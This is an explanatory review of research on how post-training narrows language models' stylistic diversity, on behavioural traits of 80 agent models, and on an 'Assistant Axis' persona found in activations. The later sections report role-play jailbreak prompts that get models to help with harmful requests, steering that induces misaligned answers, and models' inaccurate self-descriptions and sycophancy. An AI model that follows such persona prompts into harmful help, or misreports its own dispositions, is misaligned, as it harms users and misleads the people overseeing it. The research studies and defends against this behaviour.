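Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct to data. The Think model learned from the answers of only two other models, and its variety collapsed at SFT. The Instruct model's examples came from more sources, and its SFT restored some of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. They write in their summary that Instruct's variety dropped most sharply at DPO, but by their figures SFT removed more than DPO on average and on 9 of the 15 tasks, including all four that resemble ordinary chatbot use. DPO removed more on tasks such as mathematics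 problems and news summaries.

The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. On stories, the effective number of different answers out of 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in the final Instruct model, while a measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.79. Part of that rise may only reflect repetition in the base model's output, since its score rose to 0.36 at a higher temperature. Suppressing the Think model's reasoning didn't restore the lost variety, so the narrowing seems to lie in the weights rather than in reasoning before answering.

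The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning, without example answers or preferences. They kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average, and 100 percent on stories. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97 percent for the final Instruct model. On simple instructions, however, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity. Even so, these results make it unlikely that automatically checkable rewards are the main source of the Assistant's way of writing.

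The two studies agree that much of the change has happened by the end of SFT, that DPO narrows meaning further, and that the last stage has comparatively little effect. For OLMo 3 Instruct, they agree partly because they measured the same checkpoints. The pattern is less regular in other models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, for OLMo 2 models writing stories. SFT reduced it by 42.3 percent and DPO by 20.5 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model, but SFT reduced it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6 percent in the 13-billion-parameter model, so no single stage is always responsible for the loss.

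### One style for three kinds of fiction

A model can give less varied answers to each request and still keep its registers distinct. For example, it could write nearly the same condolence letter every time and nearly the same joke every time, but the letters could still read very differently from the jokes. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with stories from three sources: *The New Yorker*, guided writing workshops, and a website where anyone can publish. Four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continued each story.

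The researchers represented style with embeddings from a model trained to ignore content. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. The distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Nieth and colleagues used for Biber's features.

| Stage | Distance from human style | Variance across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
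| RLVR | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors' did, and the final model's varied about half as much as theirs. The base model received only the story, while the others received an instruction inside a chat template, so the drop at SFT reflects both the training and the change in prompt. The further drop at DPO can't come from the prompt. RLVR again changed little.

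The three kinds of human fiction differed in style by up to 0.61, but after RLVR the model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01. For these differences, the slope b in m = a + bh had fallen almost to zero, even though each prompt contained at least 40 percent of the original story. The final model's single style was closer to that of the workshop and website stories than to that of the stories from *The New Yorker*.

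The mood of the stories also changed between the base and final models. About 20 percent of the sentences in the human *New Yorker* continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47 percent for the base model and 7.5 percent for the final model. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13 percent in the base model to 45 percent in the final model, passing the human figure of 29 percent. These scores don't establish that the model has a calmer character, because they only describe sentences in a story, and a model can narrate calmly without being more inclined to avoid conflict with its user.

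Li and colleagues found the same emotional flattening in Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but a less uniform loss of stylistic variety. Their result also covers only three varieties of a single register. The models Qiu and colleagues studied did vary their grammar across requests ranging from emails to technical explanations. Post-trained models may therefore keep the broad differences between registers but lose the finer ones within them.

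### Does SFT select a register?

On one account of post-training, SFT selects a register that the base model already knows, and the later stages adjust it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) offers some support for selection. It compares how well base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predict existing text. The post-trained versions were worse overall but better at conversational phrases and common constructions such as *have a word with*. The base models had already learned these phrases, and post-training made them more probable. This evidence is indirect, because predicting a phrase in someone else's text isn't the same as using it.

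SFT can also exaggerate features of the register it selects. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model trained on teachers' comments on essays. Questions appeared in 27 percent of the teachers' comments and 41.5 percent of the model's, and the model used a smaller vocabulary.

The account works least well for openings, closings and headers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are in the same situation when they answer a question, so the situation can't explain why their conventions differ. SFT seems both to move a model towards a way of answering that assistants share and to give it conventions of its own, probably from the particular examples its developers chose. "Adjust" is also too weak a word for DPO, which removed nearly a quarter of the base model's diversity in OLMo 3 Instruct and made some conventions more distinctive.

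A register also depends on who is speaking to whom, and post-training seems to make models less responsive to that. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) tests whether models adapt to requests in informal English or in varieties such as African American English. Post-training reduced this adaptation in both popular models and models with open training recipes. In one example, a small OLMo 2 model answered in Standard English after both SFT and DPO, whether the same request was written in African American English or Standard English. Asking the model to match the user's style helped only slightly with stigmatized varieties. Measures based on function words hardly changed between the base model and DPO, so an analyst using only those measures would have missed the effect.

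## Eighty models compared as agents

An assistant working as an agent searches files, runs commands and edits code, and it writes text along the way, so researchers can measure what it does as well as how it writes. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) did both for 80 models in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They looked for traits, which are tendencies in wording or action that recur across tasks and distinguish one model from another.

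The researchers collected 345,667 records of agent runs from 21 public benchmarks. They sampled up to 30 runs for each combination of model, task and harness, which is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and returns the results of its commands. The final sample has 27,803 runs, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. About half the runs come from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose problems supply six of the 12 kinds of task, so the sample is less varied than it appears.

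### From runs to features

To measure actions, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, read every step of every run. It picked out up to three short quotes per step and assigned each to one of ten groups. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derived these groups from descriptions of agents in research papers. For example, planning means deciding what to do next, reasoning means working on information the model already has, and grounding means exchanging information with users, tools or other agents.

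The labels yield 211 features. Twelve describe how often and how variedly a model acts, 46 describe which actions occur in the same step, 103 describe which actions follow which, and 50 describe when in a run actions occur. For example, one feature is the probability that a step containing a plan comes right after a step containing an evaluation.

Another 107 features describe language. They come from LIWC-22, a program that looks up each word in lists for categories such as pronouns, politeness or positive emotion. The researchers first removed code, file paths and terminal output.

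### Separating the model from the task and the harness

Agents can behave very differently even on similar work. Gao and colleagues compared two agents that repair software, SWE-agent and HyperAgent. Executing made up 29.5 percent of SWE-agent's labelled actions and 17.3 percent of HyperAgent's, a gap they attribute to differences in workflow and in the problems sampled. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model to each feature,

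yᵢ = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the feature's value in run i and μ is a baseline. The next three terms are the amounts that the task, the harness and the model add, and eᵢ is the remainder. The researchers subtracted the estimated α and β from each value and added back their average. For example, if plans make up 30 percent of the labels in a run, and the run's task and harness add 13 points more than the average combination does, the adjusted figure is 17 percent.

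The formula has to include γ even though the researchers subtract only α and β. If nearly all the runs with a certain harness came from one model, a formula without γ would count that model's habits as part of the harness's effect, and the subtraction would remove them.

The adjustment assumes that a harness affects every model equally. If a harness includes an instruction to write a plan before each command and some models comply more than others, subtracting the harness's average effect leaves the difference in compliance, which looks like a difference in how readily the models plan.

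### Three filters

Each of the 318 features then had to pass three tests.

| Test | Measure | Minimum | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Correlation between the averages of two random halves of a model's runs on one task, corrected for the halving | .70 | 179 |
| Consistency | Average correlation between the models' scores on one task and their scores on another | .30 | 118 |
| Discrimination | Share of the remaining variance that lies between models | .10 | 79 |

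Of the 79 surviving features, 31 describe actions and 48 describe language. A feature easily passes the consistency test if a model's habit adds the same amount to it in every task. It tends to fail if models adapt to tasks in different ways, because their ranking then changes from one task to the next. The method therefore keeps features that persist across situations, as idiolects and dispositions do, and removes much of the variation that a register analyst would study.

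The last threshold is low. Differences between models account for .24 of the variance in the proportion of planning, .13 in polite words and .49 in *we*, the highest share. Even for *we*, about half the variance is between runs by the same model. The traits appear in averages over about 350 runs per model, and a user who watches a single run may see little of them.

### Models as units instead of texts

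Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature over each model's runs and factor-analyzed the averages, using the common factor model used in register research. Their factors describe how models differ, whereas Biber's describe how texts vary, because he analyzed individual texts. The two analyses can give different results on the same data.

In the invented example below, four models each write a memo and a chat message. The figures are rates per 1,000 words.

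| Model | Memo: contractions | Memo: *you* | Chat: contractions | Chat: *you* | Average: contractions | Average: *you* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 14 | 14 |

Across the eight texts, contractions and *you* correlate at .96, because both are common in chat and rare in memos. Across the four model averages they correlate at 0, because models that use more contractions are no more likely to use *you* more often. An analyst would therefore put both features on one dimension of register when comparing texts, but not when comparing models. Subtracting the average difference between memos and chat messages would also remove the correlation across texts.

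Conversely, if one developer trains its models both to plan and to write tersely, the two features will be correlated across models, even if each model's terser runs contain no more planning than its other runs.

### Six factors

The researchers analyzed actions and language separately. They kept a factor only if it explained more variance than factors from random data of the same size usually do. Two factors explain 78 percent of the variance in the action features, and four explain 71 percent of the variance in the linguistic features.

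To test stability, they repeated the whole procedure, leaving out one kind of task each time. The last column gives the average congruence coefficient between the original loadings and those from the reruns, with the lowest value in brackets.

| Factor | Main features | Opposing features | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Planning after an evaluation (.90), a reflection (.88) or another plan (.85) | Retrieving information in mid-run (−.74) | .99 (.97) |
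| Deliberate | Proportion of reasoning (.95), reasoning after executing (.92) | Grounding (−.72), executing late in the run (−.61) | .99 (.97) |
| Talkative | Function words (.95), impersonal pronouns (.91), articles (.87) | Numbers (−.83), long words (−.73) | .97 (.89) |
| Responsible | Words for people (.87), polite words (.83), *we* (.79) | *I* (−.62), words of certainty (−.61) | .97 (.93) |
| Energetic | Words of curiosity (.86), verbs (.77), positive emotion (.60) | Conjunctions (−.58), adjectives (−.51) | .93 (.86) |
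| Absolutist | Negations (.89), words such as *all* and *never* (.74) | Analytic style (−.48), adjectives (−.43) | .91 (.61) |

The action factors hardly depend on any one kind of task. The linguistic factors are less robust, since only six of the 12 reruns produced four factors. The Absolutist factor had no counterpart when the researchers left out dialogues, and only a weak one when they left out software engineering.

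Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear twice among the 78 models with published scores, once under a dated name and once under an undated one. The two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five factors and by 3.0 on the absolutist factor. If they are the same model, a high absolutist score depends more on which runs the researchers had than on the model.

### Planning that a reader can see

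The planful and deliberate factors depend heavily on what models write about their actions, so a model that plans without writing the plan down gives the annotator nothing to quote. GPT-5.1, the least planful model, either states no plan or plans once at the start and then runs long batches of commands. Almost all of OpenAI's models score below zero, perhaps partly because the company doesn't disclose the full reasoning of its commercial reasoning models. Hidden reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, scores −1.10, and GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning is readable, scores −1.28.

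The annotator, GPT-OSS-120B, is also unreliable. On 56 steps that a person labelled as well, agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.14 for reasoning and 0.22 for planning, which the model found in 22 steps and the person in 11. The taxonomy seems usable, since two of its developers reached 0.87 when they labelled sentences from research papers, but an agent's own notes are harder to classify.

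Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of runs. But if the annotator tends to label *let me* as a plan, a model that often uses the phrase will score as planful in every task, and the error will look like a stable trait in the stability tests.

Several of the planning features also measure nearly the same thing. If 80 percent of a model's steps contain a plan, about 80 percent of the steps after an evaluation will contain one, regardless of the result. The high loadings for planning after evaluations and reflections may show only that some models state plans more often than others. "States its plans" would be a safer name for the factor than "planful".

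### Whether the linguistic factors are traits

The linguistic factors are named after character traits, but the features behind them are often closer to register. The talkative factor, Zhao and colleagues point out, measures the form of sentences rather than their length. It runs from full sentences to terse notes with many numbers and technical terms, and people move from one to the other when they stop explaining and start jotting things down. Prepositions and pronouns are both at its positive pole because notes leave out both, whereas Biber's Dimension 1 has them at opposite poles.

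Responsible is a stranger name, because a model scores high by writing *we*, *you*, *please* and *thanks*, none of which shows that it takes care over its work. "Collaborative in tone" would fit the features better. An energetic model writes phrases such as *let me check* and *Great, I can see*, so the energetic factor mostly measures running commentary.

Word lists also miss context. Hunter and Grant explain in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective* that LIWC is meant to analyze form and function together by treating certain words as signs of psychological states. That is risky for coding agents, since a word list can't distinguish a class in a Python program from a class in a school. LIWC's categories for power and work load −.85 and −.69 on talkative, probably because technical notes contain many of these words in technical senses.

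About 80 models is a small sample for estimating the 1,128 correlations among the 48 linguistic features, and many of the models are successive versions from one developer. Some of the correlations also follow from how LIWC defines its categories. A single *I* counts as *I*, a personal pronoun, a pronoun, a function word and a linguistic word, and all five categories are among the 48 features.

Leaving out tasks doesn't show whether the factors depend on a few developers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this for factors from a questionnaire about assistants' habits. Most factors recurred when any one developer's models were removed, but the congruence for verbosity fell to .61 without OpenAI's four models. The linguistic factors for agents need the same test.

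Another problem is that Zhao and colleagues counted reasoning together with messages to users. These are different registers, since reasoning consists of working notes and messages address a reader. Suppose every model uses *we* and *you* 20 times per 1,000 words in messages and twice in reasoning. A model whose text is half messages would have a combined rate of 11, while one whose text is a tenth messages would have a rate of 3.8. The second model would seem less responsible, even though both use these words at the same rates in each register. Where a harness recorded replies in a structured format, the cleaning kept only fields with labels such as *analysis*, *plan* and *reasoning*, so the scores for those runs mainly describe working notes.

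This may explain why some recent models look so alike. DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from four companies but are within 0.4 standard deviations of each other on talkative, responsible and energetic. Their developers could have converged on one style, or the models' records could contain a similar proportion of reasoning. Scoring messages and reasoning separately would help decide between these explanations.

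### What models report about themselves

Giving a model a personality questionnaire is an easier way to study its character. Most such studies use the Big Five, the human traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Zhao and colleagues compared models' answers with the six factors and found an average absolute correlation of 0.11. No correlation was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Conscientiousness correlated with the planful factor at 0.12, and extraversion with the energetic factor at 0.07. Agreeableness correlated with the responsible factor at 0.20 in the wrong direction.

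Judging by the p-values, about 65 models answered the questionnaire. With that many models, unrelated scores would produce an average of about 0.10, so 0.11 is no evidence of a link, but it isn't strong evidence against one either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between planful and conscientiousness runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, which includes the 0.30 that the researchers give as typical for people.

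Experiments provide stronger evidence of a gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 tuned models psychological tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24 percent of the links between self-reported traits and task behavior were significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no significant effect on their sycophancy. In a separate comparison, tuned models answered the questionnaires more consistently than base models. Post-training thus seems to make a model's self-description more consistent without making it accurate.

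Part of the gap exists because the Big Five questions are very general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they would flip cards carefully in the game they were about to play. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behavior correlated at 0.40 on average over three tasks, while the best Big Five traits reached 0.06 to 0.07. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models still described themselves similarly but behaved differently, so answering the questions first had probably primed their behavior in the shared conversation. The correlation for honesty (how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy) fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

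Even when questions ask about assistants' own habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing too much, models' answers don't match their behavior well. Contreras compared 25 models' answers to such questions with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies and found an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but the models' answers hardly predicted how many words they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) also measures behavior instead of self-report and doesn't apply the Big Five to models. A new version's description of its own character is poor evidence that its dispositions have changed.

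### Newer models

Release date correlates positively with planful (0.42) and negatively with responsible (−0.68) and energetic (−0.53). Newer models are also somewhat less talkative (−0.36) and less deliberate (−0.24). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent work rewards models for carrying out a plan in few words rather than in the conversational style of older models.

The paper also concludes that planning helps models succeed, because planful is the only factor that correlates positively with task success (0.38). But newer models are more capable for many reasons, so planful would probably correlate with success even if stating plans made no difference. A better test would have one model do the same tasks with instructions to state more or fewer plans.

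The decline in "responsible" isn't common to all developers. Among Claude models, the score falls from 4.33 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to −0.01 for Sonnet 4.5 and −1.30 for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 3.23, but GPT-4.1 scores 0.89 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scores 0.93. Some changes are abrupt. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are among the more energetic models, but Sonnet 4.6 is well below average.

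Absolutist has no trend over time (−0.06), although Rudnicka and Juzek found that newer models use *not* more often. Their prompt asked for frank opinions on false health claims, which may explain the difference.

### Wording and action across versions

Zhao and colleagues don't report how the action factors relate to the linguistic ones, but the correlations can be calculated from the published model scores. Deliberate and talkative correlate at 0.60. The correlation drops to 0.30 without six models that score high on both (GPT-4o, three Llama 3 models, DeepSeek V2.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B). Some correlation is expected, because a model has to write out its analysis before the annotator can label it, and people and models both tend to analyze in full sentences.

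Planful correlates at −0.50 with responsible, −0.35 with absolutist and 0.33 with talkative. Release date accounts for part of the link with responsible, since planning rose over the same period that collaborative wording declined. Holding the date constant weakens the correlation to about −0.32. The other four pairs, including both with energetic, have correlations between −0.10 and 0.10. A model's running commentary is therefore almost no help in predicting how often it plans or analyzes.

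Individual updates show that the two are only loosely connected. The table gives the change in each score from the older version to the newer one, in standard deviations.

| Update | Planful | Deliberate | Talkative | Responsible | Energetic | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +1.37 | −0.48 | −1.90 | −1.15 |
| Kimi K2.6 to K2.7 Code | +0.14 | +2.72 | +0.33 | −0.26 | +0.15 | +1.61 |
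| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +1.79 | −0.33 | +1.03 | −1.29 | −1.97 | −0.45 |

GLM-5.1 plans and analyzes as much as GLM-5 but writes in a very different style. Kimi K2.7 Code analyzes far more than Kimi K2.6, while its wording changes little except on the unreliable absolutist factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in both respects. It plans more, uses fewer collaborative phrases and writes much less commentary.

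These pairs are the clearest cases, so they don't show how often wording and action change separately. Differences of less than about 0.7 mean little, given the gap between the two entries for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who switched from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 could easily have mistaken the flatter commentary for a change in how the agent works, although by these measures it planned and analyzed as before.

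## The Assistant persona inside the network

When a model's weights are public, researchers can study its activations as well as its text and actions. Activations are the numbers the network computes for each token it reads or writes. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers per token, which researchers treat as a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Lu and colleagues looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

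### A vector for each role

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from *consultant* and *gamer* to *ghost* and *hive*. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly (still identifying as an AI) or not at all.

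The researchers computed a role's vector by averaging the activations in the network's middle layer over all the tokens of the answers in which the model played that role. Full and partial performances got separate vectors, so a role such as *robot* could have two. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

Lu and colleagues then subtracted the average of these vectors from each one and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most. Four components account for 70 percent of the variance among the roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. They call the result a "persona space".

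The first component is much the same in all three models, with role loadings that correlate above .92 between any two of them. *Bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* are towards one end, and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* are towards the other. The second component varies more between models. It runs from informal to systematic roles in Gemma, and from collective roles (*swarm*, *hive*) to individual ones (*teenager*, *amateur*) in Qwen and Llama.

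### The axis and the first component

For comparison, each model also answered the 240 questions as itself, either without a system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". On the first component, these default answers are only 3 percent of the range from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine components, they are at least 27 percent of the range from either end.

Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant and the average role,

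v = a − (1/n) Σ rᵢ

where a is the mean activation in the default answers, rᵢ is the vector of role i, and n is the number of fully played roles. A text's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto v. Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers, and that the Assistant averaged (5, 2) and the roles (1, 2). The axis would be (4, 0), so only the first number would affect a text's position.

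The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component is above .60 at every layer and above .71 at the middle layer. Two random directions in a space with this many dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so the agreement is strong, but .71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

The agreement also isn't guaranteed. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the default Assistant did not lie at one end of the first component, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis as a difference of means. The result also depends on the choice of roles, just as Biber's dimensions depend on the registers in his corpus. The Assistant lies at the extreme of a set that includes many roles such as ghost and bard. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) instead analyzes social roles at five levels, from micro to macro. Its first component followed the levels almost exactly, with cosine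 similarities of .97 in a Qwen model and .96 in a Llama model, and the default assistants lay near the third and fourth levels.

### Conversations that move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay near the Assistant end by having three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The target models stayed close to the Assistant end in conversations about coding and mostly did so in those about writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

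The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10 percent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away. A measure of register would behave similarly, because people also write differently when comforting somebody than when drawing up a checklist.

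The researchers asked a model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful (r = .39 to .52). But the *angel* and *demon* roles are about equally far from the Assistant end, and only the demon often gave harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character better than it measures how moral the new character is.

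### Steering the wording and the behaviour

A correlation can't show whether the axis affects what a model does, so Lu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of v to the activations at every token. They used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, which models usually play while still calling themselves an AI.

Moderate steering away from the Assistant changed whom the models claimed to be. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Its tone was as professional as before, so the steering changed the speaker's identity but had little effect on register.

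Stronger steering also changed the register. Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose, and Llama, in the role of a planner, wrote of weaving "the tapestry of tomorrow". *Tapestry* appears in several of the published answers from steered Llama. Reinhart and colleagues had found that GPT-4o used the word often but Llama 3 did not. Readers associate the word with AI assistants, but here it appears in the persona furthest from the Assistant.

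Steering towards the Assistant mainly affected behaviour. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play someone, such as a notorious hacker, who is willing to help with a harmful request. Without steering, 65 to 89 percent of these prompts succeeded. Steering reduced the share significantly. In most cases, the models answered a harmless version of the question instead. When asked how to disrupt a business, for example, Llama suggested a boycott rather than sabotage.

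Constant steering can damage a model's answers, so Lu and colleagues also tried a correction that applies only when the model has drifted too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 3 and the projection is 5, the activation stays the same. If the projection is 1, the formula adds 2v to raise it to 3. In Qwen and Llama, this "activation capping" reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

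### The axis in base models

Lu and colleagues also looked for the persona space in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Its first three components had cosine similarities of .93, .87 and .83 with those of the tuned version, and the researchers conclude that the base model probably already had these axes.

The comparison is weaker than it appears from these figures, because the base model processed answers written by the tuned model instead of writing its own. Any property of the text, including its register, would therefore make the two sets of components more alike. Even a base model with no representation of a consultant's character would distinguish a report from a ballad.

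A steering experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took the axis from tuned models, added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, fewer speakers with a religious purpose, and more speakers who described themselves as friendly and helpful. Register alone is unlikely to explain these changes, because they affect what the speakers say about themselves. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from the base model, and that post-training adds further associations such as being an AI. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this view. Directions for traits such as sycophancy, extracted from text written by base versions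 of OLMo 3, still steered the post-trained model.

### Persona space and dimensions of register

The persona space and Biber's dimensions both reduce many measurements to a few directions, but Biber measured features of text, while the persona space is built from activations. A single activation usually means nothing to a reader, unlike a pronoun or a contraction, so Lu and colleagues had to interpret their components from the roles at each end.

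A great advantage of activations is that researchers can change them and watch what the model does. Raising a finished text's involvement score means rewriting the text, which also changes its other features.

Each point in the persona space is an average over as many as 1,200 answers, so the space shows little about how single texts vary. The same is true of the factors that Zhao and colleagues computed from whole models. Lu and colleagues found that the components accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in activations across 18,777 ordinary chat replies. They suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

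### Whether the axis partly encodes register

The axis probably still contains some of the register of the answers. Each role vector is an average over the words of the role's answers, and a bard writes differently from a reviewer. Subtracting the average role from the Assistant therefore leaves differences in both who is speaking and how they speak. The traits most opposed to the Assistant include *dramatic* and *enigmatic*, which could describe either a character or a style.

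A suitable control would have each role answer in more than one register. The following projections onto the axis are invented.

| Role | Business memo | Fireside tale |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 10 | 4 |
| Bard | 2 | −4 |

The consultant scores 8 points higher than the bard in both registers, and the memo scores 6 points higher than the tale in both roles. A researcher who compared only the consultant's memo with the bard's tale would find a 14-point difference and might attribute all of it to the persona. Lu and colleagues didn't run this control. They asked every role the same 240 questions, which holds the topic roughly constant but lets the register vary from role to role.

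Another control is to keep the text fixed and change only the description of its speaker. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this with Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, after a system prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in its activations could only come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, found a small set of directions common to all of them, and used the same procedure for contrasts of style and of topic.

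The persona directions and the style directions overlapped by 0.182, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Random sets of directions would overlap by about 0.0016. Persona and style are thus largely separate in this model, but far from independent. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the model's activations, up to 45 percent of its answers to a set of test questions were broadly misaligned, for example by recommending something harmful. A direction extracted without any difference in wording can therefore change a model's behaviour. However, reckless versus cautious is a different contrast from Assistant versus bard, so the overlap of 0.182 can't be assumed to apply to the Assistant Axis.

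Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the Assistant more directly in *Many Are My Names*, using the small model Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared features when the model answered as the Assistant, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and wrote stories. To label a feature, they strengthened and suppressed it and had another model describe the effect on the text.

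Some features changed only the tone, for instance by making the text more formal or childlike. Others made the characters behave like the Assistant, by offering help or mentioning that they were an AI. No feature gave the text the Assistant's style without changing anything else. If the Assistant has a register of its own, this model doesn't seem to represent it separately.

Danilov and colleagues also found eleven features that made the text more vivid and literary when strengthened. When they suppressed these features, the Assistant returned and commented on how one might play the character instead of playing it. The researchers also computed an axis between the Assistant and the four characters. Strengthening the features moved the model towards the characters on this axis, and suppressing them moved it towards the Assistant.

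One of these features was active in at least 97.5 percent of the samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45 percent for the teacher and 4.3 percent for the Assistant. A feature that tracked only role-playing should have been equally common for the teacher and the janitor, since both are assigned roles. The teacher's tone and subject matter were the closest to the Assistant's, which suggests that the feature partly tracks register. Among the Assistant's replies, it was most common when users expressed stress (23 percent) or anger (16 percent), and some of those replies contained stage directions and other theatrical touches. Lu and colleagues likewise found that emotional users move models away from the Assistant, and part of that drift may be a change to the register of fiction.

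### How training changes the effect of a persona

The Assistant Axis shows where a finished model's default persona lies, but not what each stage of post-training contributed. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compares the stages by measuring how much a short description of a person changes a model's choices. It covers 57 attributes, such as age, occupation and risk tolerance, in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

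The model reads a statement such as "You accept moderate risk", then a question with two possible answers, A and B. For a question q and persona P, the researchers compute the log odds of the answers,

z(q, P) = log p(A | q, P) − log p(B | q, P)

and the effect of an attribute is the difference between two personas that differ only in that attribute:

d = z(q, P₁) − z(q, P₂)

Suppose a persona must choose between joining a neighbourhood clean-up (A) and visiting an exhibition (B). If a sociable persona chooses A with probability .8 and a solitary one with probability .5, the log odds are 1.39 and 0, and the effect is the difference, 1.39. The model writes no prose, so its register can't influence the result. The effect therefore measures disposition, though only within forced choices.

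Let x be an effect before a training stage and y the same effect afterwards. The simplest hypothesis is that training multiplies every effect by the same number g, so that the prediction is ŷ = gx. Leaving out the weights that balance the attributes and tasks, two measures show how well this works:

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

R = Σ(y − gx)² / Σ(y − x)²

Q² is 1 for a perfect prediction. R is the error left when using a single multiplier, divided by the error from predicting no change. A low R means that rescaling explains most of the change.

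In an invented example, two effects are both 1 before training. If they become 1.9 and 1.7, the best multiplier is 1.8 and R is about .02, because training has strengthened both by a similar factor. If they become 2 and 0.5, the best multiplier is 1.25 and R is .90. The total change is about the same size in both cases, but in the second, training has strengthened one effect and weakened the other.

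The table gives the results for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The total change is relative to the size of the effects before the stage.

| Model | Stage | Total change | Q² with one multiplier | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
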